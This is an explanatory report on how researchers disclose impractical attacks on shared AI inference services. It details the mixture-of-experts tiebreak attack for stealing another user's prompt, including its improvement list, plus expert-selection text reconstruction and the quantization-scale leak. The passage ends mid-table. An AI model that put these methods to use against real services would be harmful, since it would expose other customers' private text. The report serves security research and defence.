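# Disclosing attacks on deployed AI inference systems that are not yet practical

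## How AI services process requests, and how attacks on them are reported

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Most people use large language models through a provider, a company that runs a model and answers requests from many customers at once. Security researchers look for ways to abuse this arrangement, such as reading another customer's text or copying part of the model. Some of what they find are impractical attacks, which work under stated assumptions but can't currently be usefully carried out against a deployed service. For example, one attack from 2024 recovers another user's prompt from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. But the attacker must repeatedly get their requests processed in the same hardware pass as the victim's.

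Researchers who find such an attack must decide whom to tell, when, and whether to publish. Their customs for doing this come from ordinary software security, where a flaw is usually in a product that somebody can fix. Attacks on AI services often instead exploit resources that users share while the service handles their requests.

### The path of a request

The provider's software splits the text of a request into tokens, short strings of characters (often a word or part of one) that the model handles as numbers. The model usually receives more than the customer typed, because the application adds its standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation before the new text. At this stage, users share the token vocabulary, and users of the same application often share identical opening instructions.

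The model then generates its reply one token at a time. *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026), a paper on caching, describes the two phases of this process. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it appends that token to the text, makes another pass to produce the next one, and repeats this until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes.

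Each pass yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is the model's raw score for that token as the next one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the logarithm of its probability, or log probability, is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so log probabilities reveal the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. The service picks the next token from these probabilities, usually by a weighted random draw. Each user's logits are separate, but they all come out of the same parameters, the numbers that training fixed inside the model. A customer who collects enough of them may learn something about the parameters, which the provider keeps secret.

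A graphics processor that handled one request at a time would waste most of its capacity, so serving software groups requests, often from different users, into a batch that the hardware processes together in one pass. Early systems finished a whole batch before admitting new requests. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), a paper on testing serving systems, a system named Orca introduced continuous batching, in which the scheduler can add a request between one token and the next. A batch can therefore change many times during a single reply, and customers normally can't see or choose which other requests are in it. Ideally, one user's text has no effect on another user's answer, and attacks on batching exploit designs in which it does.

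Users may also share stored results of earlier computation. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the server keeps two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, the keys and the values, in the KV cache. Otherwise the model would have to redo a great deal of arithmetic at each pass. For one request, the cache grows in proportion to T × L × d, where T is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of its internal vectors. According to *LLMRunner*, the cache can reach tens of gigabytes across many requests and take up more of the processor's memory than anything else.

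Because those results take a lot of computation, many services reuse them across requests. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the server fetches the stored results for the matching part and computes only the rest. *Kalypso* (2026), a paper on database-style uses of language models, explains that two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, do this automatically. The technique is called prefix caching, prompt caching or context caching, and *DualMap* (2026), a paper on distributing requests among servers, treats the three names as synonyms. SGLang keeps its stored prefixes in a tree and discards the least recently used. The provider's cache settings determine whether one customer's request can reuse results computed for another's. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of serving methods, calls sharing across customers "double-edged" in light of the security literature.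 Sharing saves computation, but it also makes the speed of one customer's reply depend on what another customer recently sent.

Any customer can observe that dependence by timing responses. Engineers judge a serving system by its time to first token and its time between tokens. *Oneiros* (2025), a paper on serving several customers from the same hardware, uses both to measure latency. Reusing a stored prefix shortens the time to first token.

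Finally, the service streams the reply, sending tokens to the customer as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words in transit, but whoever runs the network along the way can still see the sizes and times of the packets. Here users share the network, and the observer need not be a customer of the AI service.

### What can make an attack impractical

A threat model is the set of assumptions researchers make about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers. Much research assumes something in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's general design but not its parameters. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, size, rounding or another by-product of computation instead of through the intended output. Examples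 include the quick reply to a cached prompt and the size of an encrypted packet.

An attack can succeed under its threat model and still be useless against a live service. The obstacle may be any of the following, each illustrated with an invented example.

| Obstacle | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Access the attacker lacks | The attack needs the model's parameters, which the provider has never released. |
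| Cost | Recovering one sentence takes forty million paid requests. |
| Unusual configuration | The leak appears only with a memory-saving option that few services switch on. |
| Noise in the signal | A cached prompt returns 2 milliseconds sooner, but network delay has a standard deviation of 50. |
| Small consequence | After a week's work the attacker learns roughly how long a stranger's question was. |

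One obstacle can worsen another. Noise, for example, often raises the cost of an attack because the attacker has to take more measurements. Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by the square root of n, so the attacker in the fourth row would need 2,500 measurements to reduce an error of 50 milliseconds to 1 millisecond. This assumes the attacker can repeat the measurement. With a shared cache, the attacker often can't simply repeat it, because the first request puts the guessed prompt into the cache and makes the next reply fast whether or not the victim sent that prompt.

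Some obstacles to an attack also last longer than others. A provider may turn on an unusual option to save memory, without knowing that a published attack was harmless only because the option was off. An attack that is too expensive today may become affordable as prices fall. The harm an attack would do is harder to judge in advance, because it depends on who the victim is.

### Coordinated disclosure

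In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw privately notifies the vendor (in software security, the maker of the affected product) before publishing on an agreed or announced date. The notice includes enough detail to reproduce the flaw. During the embargo, the period between private notice and publication, the vendor confirms the problem and prepares a fix. The finder, the vendor, or both then publish, ideally when the fix is ready. If the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

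The procedure developed as a compromise. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* contrasts it with no disclosure, which keeps everything private, and with full disclosure, in which the finder publishes every detail at once so that users can protect themselves and press the vendor to act. In February 2002, two security specialists tried to make this compromise a written standard. Their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), asked vendors to acknowledge a report within 7 days and to attempt a fix within 30. A vendor could then request a grace period of up to 30 more days, in which the reporter withheld details that would help attackers while customers repaired their systems. The draft never became a standard. Christey explained in a mailing-list message of December 2002 that they had withdrawn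 it because many members of an IETF security group doubted that a body for technical protocols should be adopting "human practices".

Vendors and finders disagreed about what "responsible" meant. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw before it was fixed, while finders thought the same of leaving a reported flaw unfixed. In July 2010, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* proposed dropping the term as too subjective. Microsoft kept most of the procedure but allowed publication before a fix once attacks were under way, which outsiders could observe. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also rejects the term because it implies a value judgment. "Responsible disclosure" is still used in writing about AI, usually for the same procedure.

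The customary 90-day disclosure deadline comes mostly from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the date for over a decade, and found that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A fixed deadline gave vendors a reason to hurry (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws, and only 95 had become public without a fix. It rarely made exceptions, but it waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, side-channel flaws in computer processors. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, gives 90 days as the industry's baseline, but lists 45 for CERT/CC and 120 for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws.

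That baseline is now shrinking. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix existed, and would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed since 2021 for users to install the fix. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window for flaws the company reports to others from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organizations mainly cite the growing likelihood that somebody else using AI tools will find the same flaw during the embargo. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a developer's account of using AI agents to find a flaw while knowing only roughly what it concerned.

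A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules. It matters because a provider's ordinary terms of service may forbid the testing that uncovers a flaw. Programs differ widely in what they cover.

### Where the procedure fits badly

An impractical attack may have no affected product. Researchers often demonstrate an attack on a freely available model running on their own machines, and they cannot tell from outside whether any provider uses the vulnerable configuration. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a comparable case under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?" The coordinators had published a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a model's parameters step by step, is open to inputs crafted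 to make it misclassify, but they could find no suitable party to notify. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed it in anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the developers who had.

At other times, a report has too many possible recipients. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, yet researchers commonly report it to a single developer or to none. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of 12 reporting systems by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers repeatedly asked where to report them. Often the reports had to go to several places, each with its own form. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, conclude that machine learning needs a disclosure process designed for it.

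These attacks can also be hard to fix. If a leak comes from sharing a cache or a batch, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and the remedy is to give up some of the savings from sharing. Christey and Wysopal warned reporters that a vendor might need more than 30 days when the problem lay in an insecure design, and Anthropic makes a similar allowance for flaws that require a change to a specification. A hosted service is easier to update than software on customers' machines, because the provider can change it centrally and customers install nothing. But this removes a common reason for publishing, which is to get users to update. Outsiders also have little means of checking the repair, a difficulty that Silvanovich notes for any code that vendors do not ship to users.

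An embargo gives a provider time to fix a usable flaw before attackers learn about it. Secrecy helps much less if nobody can use the flaw, and the provider may reasonably give the report low priority or decline to act. Under the rules Project Zero described in 2025, if a vendor refused to fix a flaw, the team opened the report to public discussion, as it would for a bug with no bearing on security.

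A vendor's refusal can be based on a poor estimate of the risk, though. CERT/CC expects makers of AI systems to underestimate how hostile the systems' environment is, as makers of internet-connected devices did. The 2002 draft warned vendors not to assume that the risk was limited to what the reporter had demonstrated, because further analysis or a new tool sometimes makes a theoretical flaw easy to exploit.

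## Stealing another user's prompt from a mixture-of-experts model

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, February 2024) showed that one customer's request can change another customer's answer if a server processes the two in the same batch. That October, the same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini showed how to use this effect to read the other customer's prompt. Nobody has publicly shown either attack working against a live service.

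### Overfilling an expert

A language model is a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all of the layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores how well each token suits each expert. Only the best-matching experts process the token, so the model can have a very large number of parameters while using a small part of them on each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which Mistral released for anyone to run, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and in each layer, two of the eight process any given token.

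Mixtral uses token choice, in which the router picks experts for each token separately. This may send many tokens to a few experts while the others sit idle, so some token-choice designs cap the number of tokens an expert accepts. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) defines the cap for a batch of n tokens as c·k·n/N, rounded up, where N is the number of experts, k is the number of experts per token, and c is a capacity factor that leaves some slack. An expert drops any tokens beyond the cap. A dropped token still goes on to the next layer, but without that expert's contribution, which can change the model's answer.

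When each expert has a cap on how many tokens it accepts from a batch, an attacker can send many tokens that favor one expert and fill its places, so that it drops the victim's tokens. This can degrade the victim's answer or change it in a way the attacker intended. Mixtral as released has no cap and is not vulnerable, so the main obstacle to the attack was that it needed an unusual configuration. Hayes and colleagues called their demonstration a "proof-of-concept attack in a toy experimental setting". They also doubted that it posed much practical risk, but they published it anyway, and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later accepted it.

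### Experts that pick their tokens

The October attack needs a different kind of routing, called expert choice. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, by Zhou, Lei and colleagues at Google, introduced it in 2022. Each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch by their scores for that expert and takes the top K, where K is the expert's capacity. Every expert therefore processes the same number of tokens, but a token may go to several experts, one, or none.

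The method was attractive because it made training more efficient. In Google's tests, a model using expert choice matched the text-prediction accuracy of one using a leading token-choice method in less than half as many steps. Expert choice also doesn't need spare capacity to avoid dropping tokens. Zhou (2022) wrote in a blog post that token-choice systems must set aside two to eight times the calculated capacity for this purpose.

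Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini calculate an expert's capacity as

K = B · L · γ / N

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, L is the length of the longest one in tokens, γ is the capacity factor and N is the number of experts. With B = 32, L = 40, γ = 1 and N = 8, each expert takes K = 160 tokens. The server pads shorter sequences to 40 tokens, so the batch has 1,280 positions, and the eight experts together have 1,280 places. The attacker can influence K, because adding one long sequence to the batch raises L.

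When an expert has room for only one more token, one customer's token may get the last place and another customer's may be left out. The attacker can see whether their own token got the place, even though they can't see the victim's answer.

### How a tie reveals a correct guess

MoE Tiebreak Leakage, an attack by Yona and colleagues, recovers a prompt from left to right, one token at a time. Suppose each letter is a token, the victim's prompt is "cat", and the attacker has worked out "ca". The attacker picks an expert and fills all but one of its places with blockers, tokens that score higher for that expert than the victim's next letter does. The attacker also adds a probe to the batch, which is "ca" followed by a guess at the third letter.

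Mixtral processes tokens from left to right, so its internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the guess is right, the attacker's "t" and the victim's "t" have the same representation when they reach the first set of experts, and therefore the same score, so they tie for the last place. The sorting function in the experiment breaks ties by position in the batch, so whichever letter comes first gets the place. The table shows this with invented scores, including 0.31 for the victim's "t".

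| Probe | Score of last letter | Probe ahead of victim | Probe behind victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.44 | Gets the place | Gets the place |
| cat | 0.31 | Gets the place | Loses the place |
| cab | 0.12 | Loses the place | Loses the place |

The attacker therefore sends each guess twice, once ahead of the victim's prompt and once behind it. The attacker gets different outputs for the probe only if the guess is correct, because the expert then processes the probe's last letter in the first batch and drops it in the second. After a correct guess, the attacker adds the letter to the known part of the prompt and starts on the next one.

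The attacker doesn't know how many of the victim's other tokens may also score highly for the chosen expert and take up places there, so the attacker has to repeat each guess with different numbers of blockers. To recover one token of an M-token message, the attacker tries each of V possible tokens in about M arrangements. The attacker repeats this for all M tokens, so the number of queries grows in proportion to V·M².

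Changes in the probe's output can also mislead the attacker. Rounding errors can shift the output slightly. The unknown end of the victim's message can push earlier letters out of some other expert. Because the probe repeats the known part of the message, its earlier letters also tie with the victim's, which can cause a second drop elsewhere. The attacker has to establish that the change came from the chosen expert, and this check takes up most of the work in the attack.

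### What the attacker needs

The threat model has three assumptions. The first is white-box access, meaning that the attacker can run a copy of the model locally to find blockers for each expert and interpret the returned outputs. This is easy when the model's parameters are public but impossible for a commercial model with secret parameters, unless the attacker has stolen them.

Second, the attacker must control placement in the batch. They must know that their requests share a batch with the victim's, supply nearly everything else in it, and be able to put the probe on either side of the victim's request. Customers of a normal service can't do any of this, because the provider's scheduler decides what goes into each batch.

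The third assumption is that the victim's message appears in many batches. Each guess takes two batches, and the same message must be in both, as well as in every batch used for later guesses. A person who types a question once gives the attacker only one chance. The assumption would be more plausible for software that sends identical text repeatedly, but the attacker would still have to be in the right batch each time.

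The attack also depends on how the software orders equal scores. Yona and colleagues used version 2.2.0 of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on an Nvidia graphics processor. In that setting, PyTorch's selection function orders equal scores predictably only in lists of more than 32 items, so they used padding to keep the experts' capacity above 32. On an ordinary processor, the function ordered equal scores inconsistently.

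### What the experiment found

No available model met these conditions, so Yona and colleagues built one. They kept the first two of Mixtral's 32 layers and replaced the router with one that uses expert choice. They also rounded the router's scores, since tiny numerical differences between identical tokens would otherwise prevent exact ties. In their published code, they call this rounding a simplifying assumption. The victim's secret messages were 1 to 11 tokens long and contained only lowercase letters and spaces, so the attacker had 27 possibilities for each token instead of the 32,000 in Mixtral's vocabulary.

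Under these conditions, the attack recovered 996 of 1,000 messages completely, and 4,833 of their 4,838 tokens. The messages were very short, with fewer than five tokens on average. Recovering each token took up to about 100 queries to the target model on average, and many more runs of the attacker's local copy.

These results show that the leak exists and that an attacker can use it to recover exact text. They don't reliably indicate how many queries an attack on a real prompt would take. For an 11-token message, the worst case with the experiment's 27 candidate tokens is about 2 × 27 × 11 = 594 queries per token. With all 32,000 tokens as candidates, it would be about 704,000. An attacker could do much better than the worst case by trying likely words first, but the victim's message would still have to be in the batch for every query, which in effect requires the victim's cooperation.

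### Why it is infeasible at present

Yona and colleagues call the attack "infeasible at present" against real systems, citing mainly the check on where the change came from. For this check, the attacker runs the local copy once for every combination of experts that could process the token, records each output, and looks for the one closest to the target model's. In each layer, each of the N experts either processes the token or doesn't, so a layer allows 2^N combinations and D layers allow 2^(DN).

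Two layers of eight experts have 2^16 = 65,536 combinations, which a computer can enumerate. All 32 layers of Mixtral have 2^256, or roughly 10^77, which is too many for any computer.

As a shortcut in the experiment, Yona and colleagues first estimated the token's path through the experts, then recorded only paths that differed from the estimate in at most four places. With two layers, that leaves 2,517 of 65,536 paths. The same limit would leave about 178 million paths in the full model, which is manageable, but an estimate across 32 layers would probably be wrong in more than four places. The researchers concede that the shortcut doesn't solve the general scaling problem.

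They also list untested ways others might improve the attack. The table pairs each with the difficulty it would reduce.

| Suggested improvement | Difficulty it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Choose blockers that do not disturb other tokens in the batch | False signals |
| Learn to infer a token's path from the output | The 2^(DN) local search |
| Attack the last set of experts instead of the first | The 2^(DN) local search |
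| Use the relative rank of two tokens instead of an exact tie | Dependence on rounding and on the sorting function |
| Put several probes in one batch | Number of target queries |
| Search the possible positions by halving, or let a language model propose the next token | Number of target queries |
| Find blockers and interpret outputs by querying the target | White-box access |

Together, these changes could greatly reduce the work the attack takes and remove the need for the model's parameters. But they would not let the attacker choose who shares the batch, or help against a model that uses another form of routing. The victim would also still have to send the same message repeatedly, although fewer times.

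### Whether any deployed model was exposed

No publicly documented language model is known to have used expert choice across different customers' requests. Security aside, the method suits ordinary text generation badly because whether a token ranks among an expert's top K depends on the scores of later tokens, which don't exist yet during generation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2022 and noted that the method also doesn't directly apply to very small batches, which may occur when a model is serving users.

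The same dependence causes a problem in training, where later tokens are present and the model can learn to exploit them. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts (2024)* calculates that, in one model with nine expert layers, the pattern of selections could carry more than 50 bits per token about later text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. When the experts in a test model picked from groups of just 512 tokens, its training error fell abnormally. Shuffling the tokens removed the effect, so the model had apparently been using the selections to get information about later tokens.

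Developers who train with this kind of selection therefore tend to replace it for generation. *Mixture-of-Depths (2024)*, which lets tokens skip whole blocks of the model, uses a small predictor to estimate whether a token would have made the top K. *MoMa (2024)*, on a model for text and images, adds similar predictors after the main training. The predictors in both papers use the token's own representation, which already reflects the text before it. This also stops other customers' tokens from affecting the decision, although the designers were solving a different problem.

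Evidence about specific models supports this. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models (2024)* reports that one research team used expert choice in the half of a T5 model that reads the input but kept token choice in the half that writes the output. Zhang and colleagues report that large text-generating models "universally adopt" token choice, and name Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Kimi K2 as examples. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, an account of how to serve Meta's Llama 4 models in production, describes token choice without dropping any tokens, which also rules out the February 2024 attack.

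These sources contain little about closed models. Yona and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 1.5 is a mixture-of-experts model but don't describe its routing. Unlike the other sources, *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes isolation between users as already broken in "some widely used" mixture-of-experts architectures. It cites the two 2024 attacks as evidence, but both needed a modified Mixtral. The description may be fair for token-choice systems that cap the number of tokens per expert and drop the excess, but the experiments don't support it for expert choice in deployed text generators.

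Expert choice could still return in diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that it suits these models. All the positions are present at every step, so no future tokens are missing. In one of their training comparisons, expert choice reached a given level of error in 10.6 hours, while token choice took about 20. They also converted an existing model to expert choice by changing only the selection rule and then training it further. An operator who adopted such a model and let its experts choose among tokens from different customers would recreate the condition the attack depends on.

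The letter-by-letter method would not work unchanged on a diffusion model, though, because each token's representation depends on the text after it as well as before it. A probe that matched only the beginning of the victim's prompt might not produce a tie.

Some designers now cite privacy as a reason to avoid routing across a batch. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) has tokens compete for experts only within their own sequence, partly because selection across users "risks information leakage". *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's score with a fixed threshold learned in training. This keeps the experts' loads nearly balanced, and a token's route no longer depends on its neighbors in the batch. In the larger test model, this method also predicted text better than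 token choice routing.

### Publishing with nobody to notify

Yona and colleagues report no private notice to any provider in the main text or the appendices. It is hard to see whom they would have notified, because no service was known to be affected and expert choice is a published method that anybody can implement, much like the training algorithm for which CERT/CC found no owner. The closest thing to a vendor was Google, where researchers had invented the method. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona worked at Google DeepMind, but whether they raised the matter inside the company is not public.

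The researchers concede that their threat model "assumes unrealistic attacker capabilities", but they published the attack because they believe later research can make such attacks more practical. They also expect other routing strategies to have similar weaknesses, and they want developers to test each efficiency measure for leaks before adopting it. They mainly recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch. If that isn't possible, they suggest randomizing something, such as the order of the batch or the experts' capacity, because the attack requires precise control over both.

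This advice is useful mainly to people who design models and serving software. They can follow it easily at the design stage, whereas a provider that had already trained a model around expert choice would have to change the model's routing and perhaps retrain it. Delaying disclosure until a vulnerable product appeared would have given one company time to prepare a fix, but other designers would not have been warned in the meantime.

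Publication also gave potential attackers a detailed account, including pseudocode, the routing code and a list of possible improvements. The list is the hardest part to defend publishing because an attacker could use it to decide where to begin, but defenders can also use it to see which obstacles not to rely on. A developer who felt protected by the 2^256 combinations would learn that attacking the last layer might make the search unnecessary. The immediate risk was small because there was no known target.

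Later work bore out part of the forecast. Subsequent attacks extended the general warning about shared batches but did little to develop the tiebreak method itself. Küchler and colleagues, including Shumailov, showed that someone who can alter a model's structure before deployment could plant a hidden mechanism that copies one user's output into another's. They described the 2024 leaks as inefficient, and their own attack is far more efficient. But it requires a different kind of attacker, one with much greater access who can tamper with the model.

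The team also released a defense in the same paper, a program that analyzes a model's sequence of operations and proves whether one user's input can influence another's output. A developer can use it without knowing which attack to expect. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later reported a leak between users that doesn't require experts and arises from a way of compressing numbers during inference. Hayes, who had helped predict further leaks, also worked on that paper.

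### Reading text from the choice of experts

Expert selections can also reveal text without any competition between users. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, February 2026) examines how much an attacker could learn from a record of which experts processed each token. The attacker sees no scores, outputs or internal representations. The attack works on token-choice models, which are widely used, and does not require a shared batch.

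They tested it on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. It has 24 layers of 32 experts, and each layer selects four experts per token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's selection can carry at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and 24 layers at most 363. The actual amount is lower because the model doesn't use all combinations equally and the information in different layers' selections overlaps. Adding up the measured values for each layer gives an upper bound of 206 bits. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and identifying one takes about 17.6 bits, so the record of selections has ample room for the information needed to identify a token.

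To test whether an attacker could recover text from expert selections, Nuriyev and Kulp ran a mixture-of-experts model on 100 million tokens of web text and recorded the selections. They then trained two decoders to reconstruct the text from these selections. A small network that processed each token separately identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A second decoder, which processed 32 tokens together and could use the context, identified 91.2%. Replacing some selections with random ones reduced accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction.

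The open question is how an attacker would get the record. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that a dishonest operator of one machine in a distributed system could read it directly, or that somebody near the hardware could infer it from power use or electromagnetic emissions. In their experiments, they assume that the attacker already has an exact record from all 24 layers and can train a decoder on the same kind of model. They did not test whether a decoder trained on one kind of model works on another.

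Real measurements may be much coarser than a token-by-token record. *MoEcho (2025)*, an earlier study of hardware side channels, used the total number of tokens that reached each expert while the model read a prompt. Its attack tried to identify from these totals which of 116 common illnesses a question concerned. On a busy server, the totals would also include other customers' tokens.

Nuriyev and Kulp left this step out of their paper. They write in the ethics statement that because they omit methods for extracting the selections from side-channel measurements, the work mainly advances theory and does not provide a practical way to breach a real system. They don't make clear whether they withheld such a method or studied only the second half of the attack, though elsewhere they describe their experiments as focused on that half.

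The omission offers limited protection in either case. *MoEcho*, which Nuriyev and Kulp cite, had already described a way to infer expert activity from an Nvidia processor's performance counters. Withholding details would matter more for power and electromagnetic measurements, for which they cite no working example. But they released their code and dataset, so an attacker who solved the measurement problem would have a head start on the decoding. Defenders can act without knowing the missing step. Their paper advises providers to protect records of expert selections as carefully as the text itself, and to log or return them only if they do the same with the tokens.

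## Leaking another user's tokens through shared quantization

The researchers who devised the 2024 attack on mixture-of-experts models expected later work to relax its unusual conditions. In April 2026, Foerster and colleagues did so in *Quantamination*, which exploits quantization, a common way of making inference cheaper.

### How a shared scale leaks

Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. Models usually compute with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and converting these to 8 bits saves memory and time. According to *FP8 W8A8*, a documentation page for the model-serving program vLLM, the 8-bit floating-point format FP8 halves memory use and gives up to 1.6 times the throughput.

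An operator can quantize a model's parameters once, before deployment, because they stay the same. The activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each token, differ with every request. Static quantization fixes their expected range in advance from sample data. Dynamic quantization measures the range during each pass, which takes extra computation but usually preserves more accuracy.

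The operator must also decide how many activations share one scale. In per-tensor quantization, the server finds the largest and smallest activation in the whole batch and calculates a single step size:

α = (max − min) / 255

It then rounds every activation to the nearest of 256 levels spaced α apart. Customers in the same batch therefore share α.

Suppose the attacker's activations run from −1 to 1. If nothing else in the batch falls outside that range, the step size α is 2/255, or about 0.0078. If the victim's token produces an activation of 2, the range becomes −1 to 2 and α rises to 3/255, or about 0.0118, so the server rounds the attacker's activations more coarsely.

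| Attacker's activation | Rounded with α = 2/255 | Rounded with α = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.3137 | 0.3059 |
| −0.72 | −0.7216 | −0.7176 |
| 0.05 | 0.0471 | 0.0471 |

The third value happens to stay the same, but each layer has many activations, and the ones that change slightly alter the attacker's log probabilities. If all the victim's activations had stayed between −1 and 1, α would not have changed. The attacker would probably still have learned something from another layer, because the server calculates new scales throughout the model and the request with the widest range varies from layer to layer.

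### Recovering the text

During decoding, the quantization scale in a batch of two depends on one of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. The attacker can't work backward from a small change in log probability to the victim's token, so they guess tokens and compare the effects.

At each step, the attacker records the log probability of the most likely next token in their own reply. Later, they repeat the step on a local copy of the model, with a candidate token in place of the victim's token. If the result matches the recorded value to within one millionth, they accept the candidate and move to the next position. They use a language model's predictions to choose which candidates to try first.

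This makes the attack much less demanding than the one from 2024. The attacker needs to share a batch with the victim only once, and can do all the guessing afterward on their own computer. This attack also recovers the reply as the server generates it, while the 2024 attack recovered the prompt.

| Assumption | 2024 attack | *Quantamination* |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the service | Expert-choice routing across customers | Per-tensor dynamic quantization |
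| Sharing a batch | For every guess, on a chosen side of the victim | During one reply, in any order |
| Rest of the batch | Almost all supplied by the attacker | Nothing else, in a batch of two |
| What the attacker observes | Changes in the output for a probe | One log probability per token |
| Local copy of the model | Required | Required, unless the attacker can test guesses through the service |

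An attacker who doesn't use a local copy has to fill many of the service's batches entirely with their own requests, one of which stands in for the victim's. The service must also always choose the most likely token. If it draws tokens at random, as services usually do, the attacker can't easily recreate the text they were receiving when they shared a batch with the victim.

The batch of two is a simplification. Foerster and colleagues argue that with a batch of N requests, an attacker can submit N − 1 identical ones, which reduces the problem to two distinct inputs. This works only if the attacker can fill every place except the victim's. If the batch contains requests from two other users, the attacker might have to test pairs of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The researchers acknowledge that larger batches may add noise but argue that the leak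 would remain.

They also assume that two requests stay in the same batch until one of them finishes. Serving programs tend to keep a running request in its batch, but with continuous batching, any new request that joins can change the quantization scale partway through a reply.

The attack is also harder when the attacker can't see the victim's prompt. When testing a candidate, the attacker gives the local copy only the victim's tokens recovered so far. In the experiments that was the victim's entire text, but in a real conversation the reply follows a prompt. The activations for each token of the reply depend on that prompt, so even the correct candidate could fail to match. An attacker who knew an application's standing instructions still wouldn't know the customer's question.

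### What the experiments found

Foerster and colleagues tested three small language models on secret texts of up to 20 tokens. They made 100 attempts in each setting and stopped any that took longer than four hours. The accuracy figures cover only the attempts that finished.

| Model | Source of the secret text | Finished attempts | Tokens recovered | Candidates tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
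| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100.0% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100.0% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100.0% | 985 |

The headline result of 99.6 to 100% covers only the cases in which the attack had time to finish, and in those it was almost always right. It finished more often when the model predicted the secret text well. TinyStories-1M, which was trained only on simple children's stories, predicted Wikipedia text poorly, so the search often ran out of time. Random guessing would take about 25,000 candidates per token.

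The first token required testing the most candidates, roughly 5,000 to 7,000, because no earlier text narrowed the choice. In children's stories, later tokens required only 20 to 65 on average. Foerster and colleagues expect real attacks to resemble the easier cases, since the model itself writes the reply that the attacker is trying to recover. That is reasonable for the number of candidates, but the largest model they tested had 135 million parameters and ran on ordinary Intel processors, while commercial services typically run far larger models on graphics processors.

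A second experiment shows how much the attack depends on having a list of possible answers. The victim submitted an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier, and the attacker tried to identify it from a public collection of 10,000 images. When the collection contained the victim's image, an attacker who chose their own input carefully found it in all ten attempts on each of three networks. When it did not, the attacker tried to infer the digit instead and was right 10 to 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. Text is more exposed than images because a public vocabulary lists every token the victim's reply could contain.

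### Which software shares the scale

The survey in *Quantamination* lists four widely used frameworks with a setting that calculates one scale for the whole batch.

| Framework | Affected setting | Per-tensor scaling |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Converting a model to FP8 as it loads | Default |
| ONNX Runtime | Dynamic quantization to 8-bit integers | Default |
| PyTorch | Dynamic quantization through its general-purpose tools | Default |
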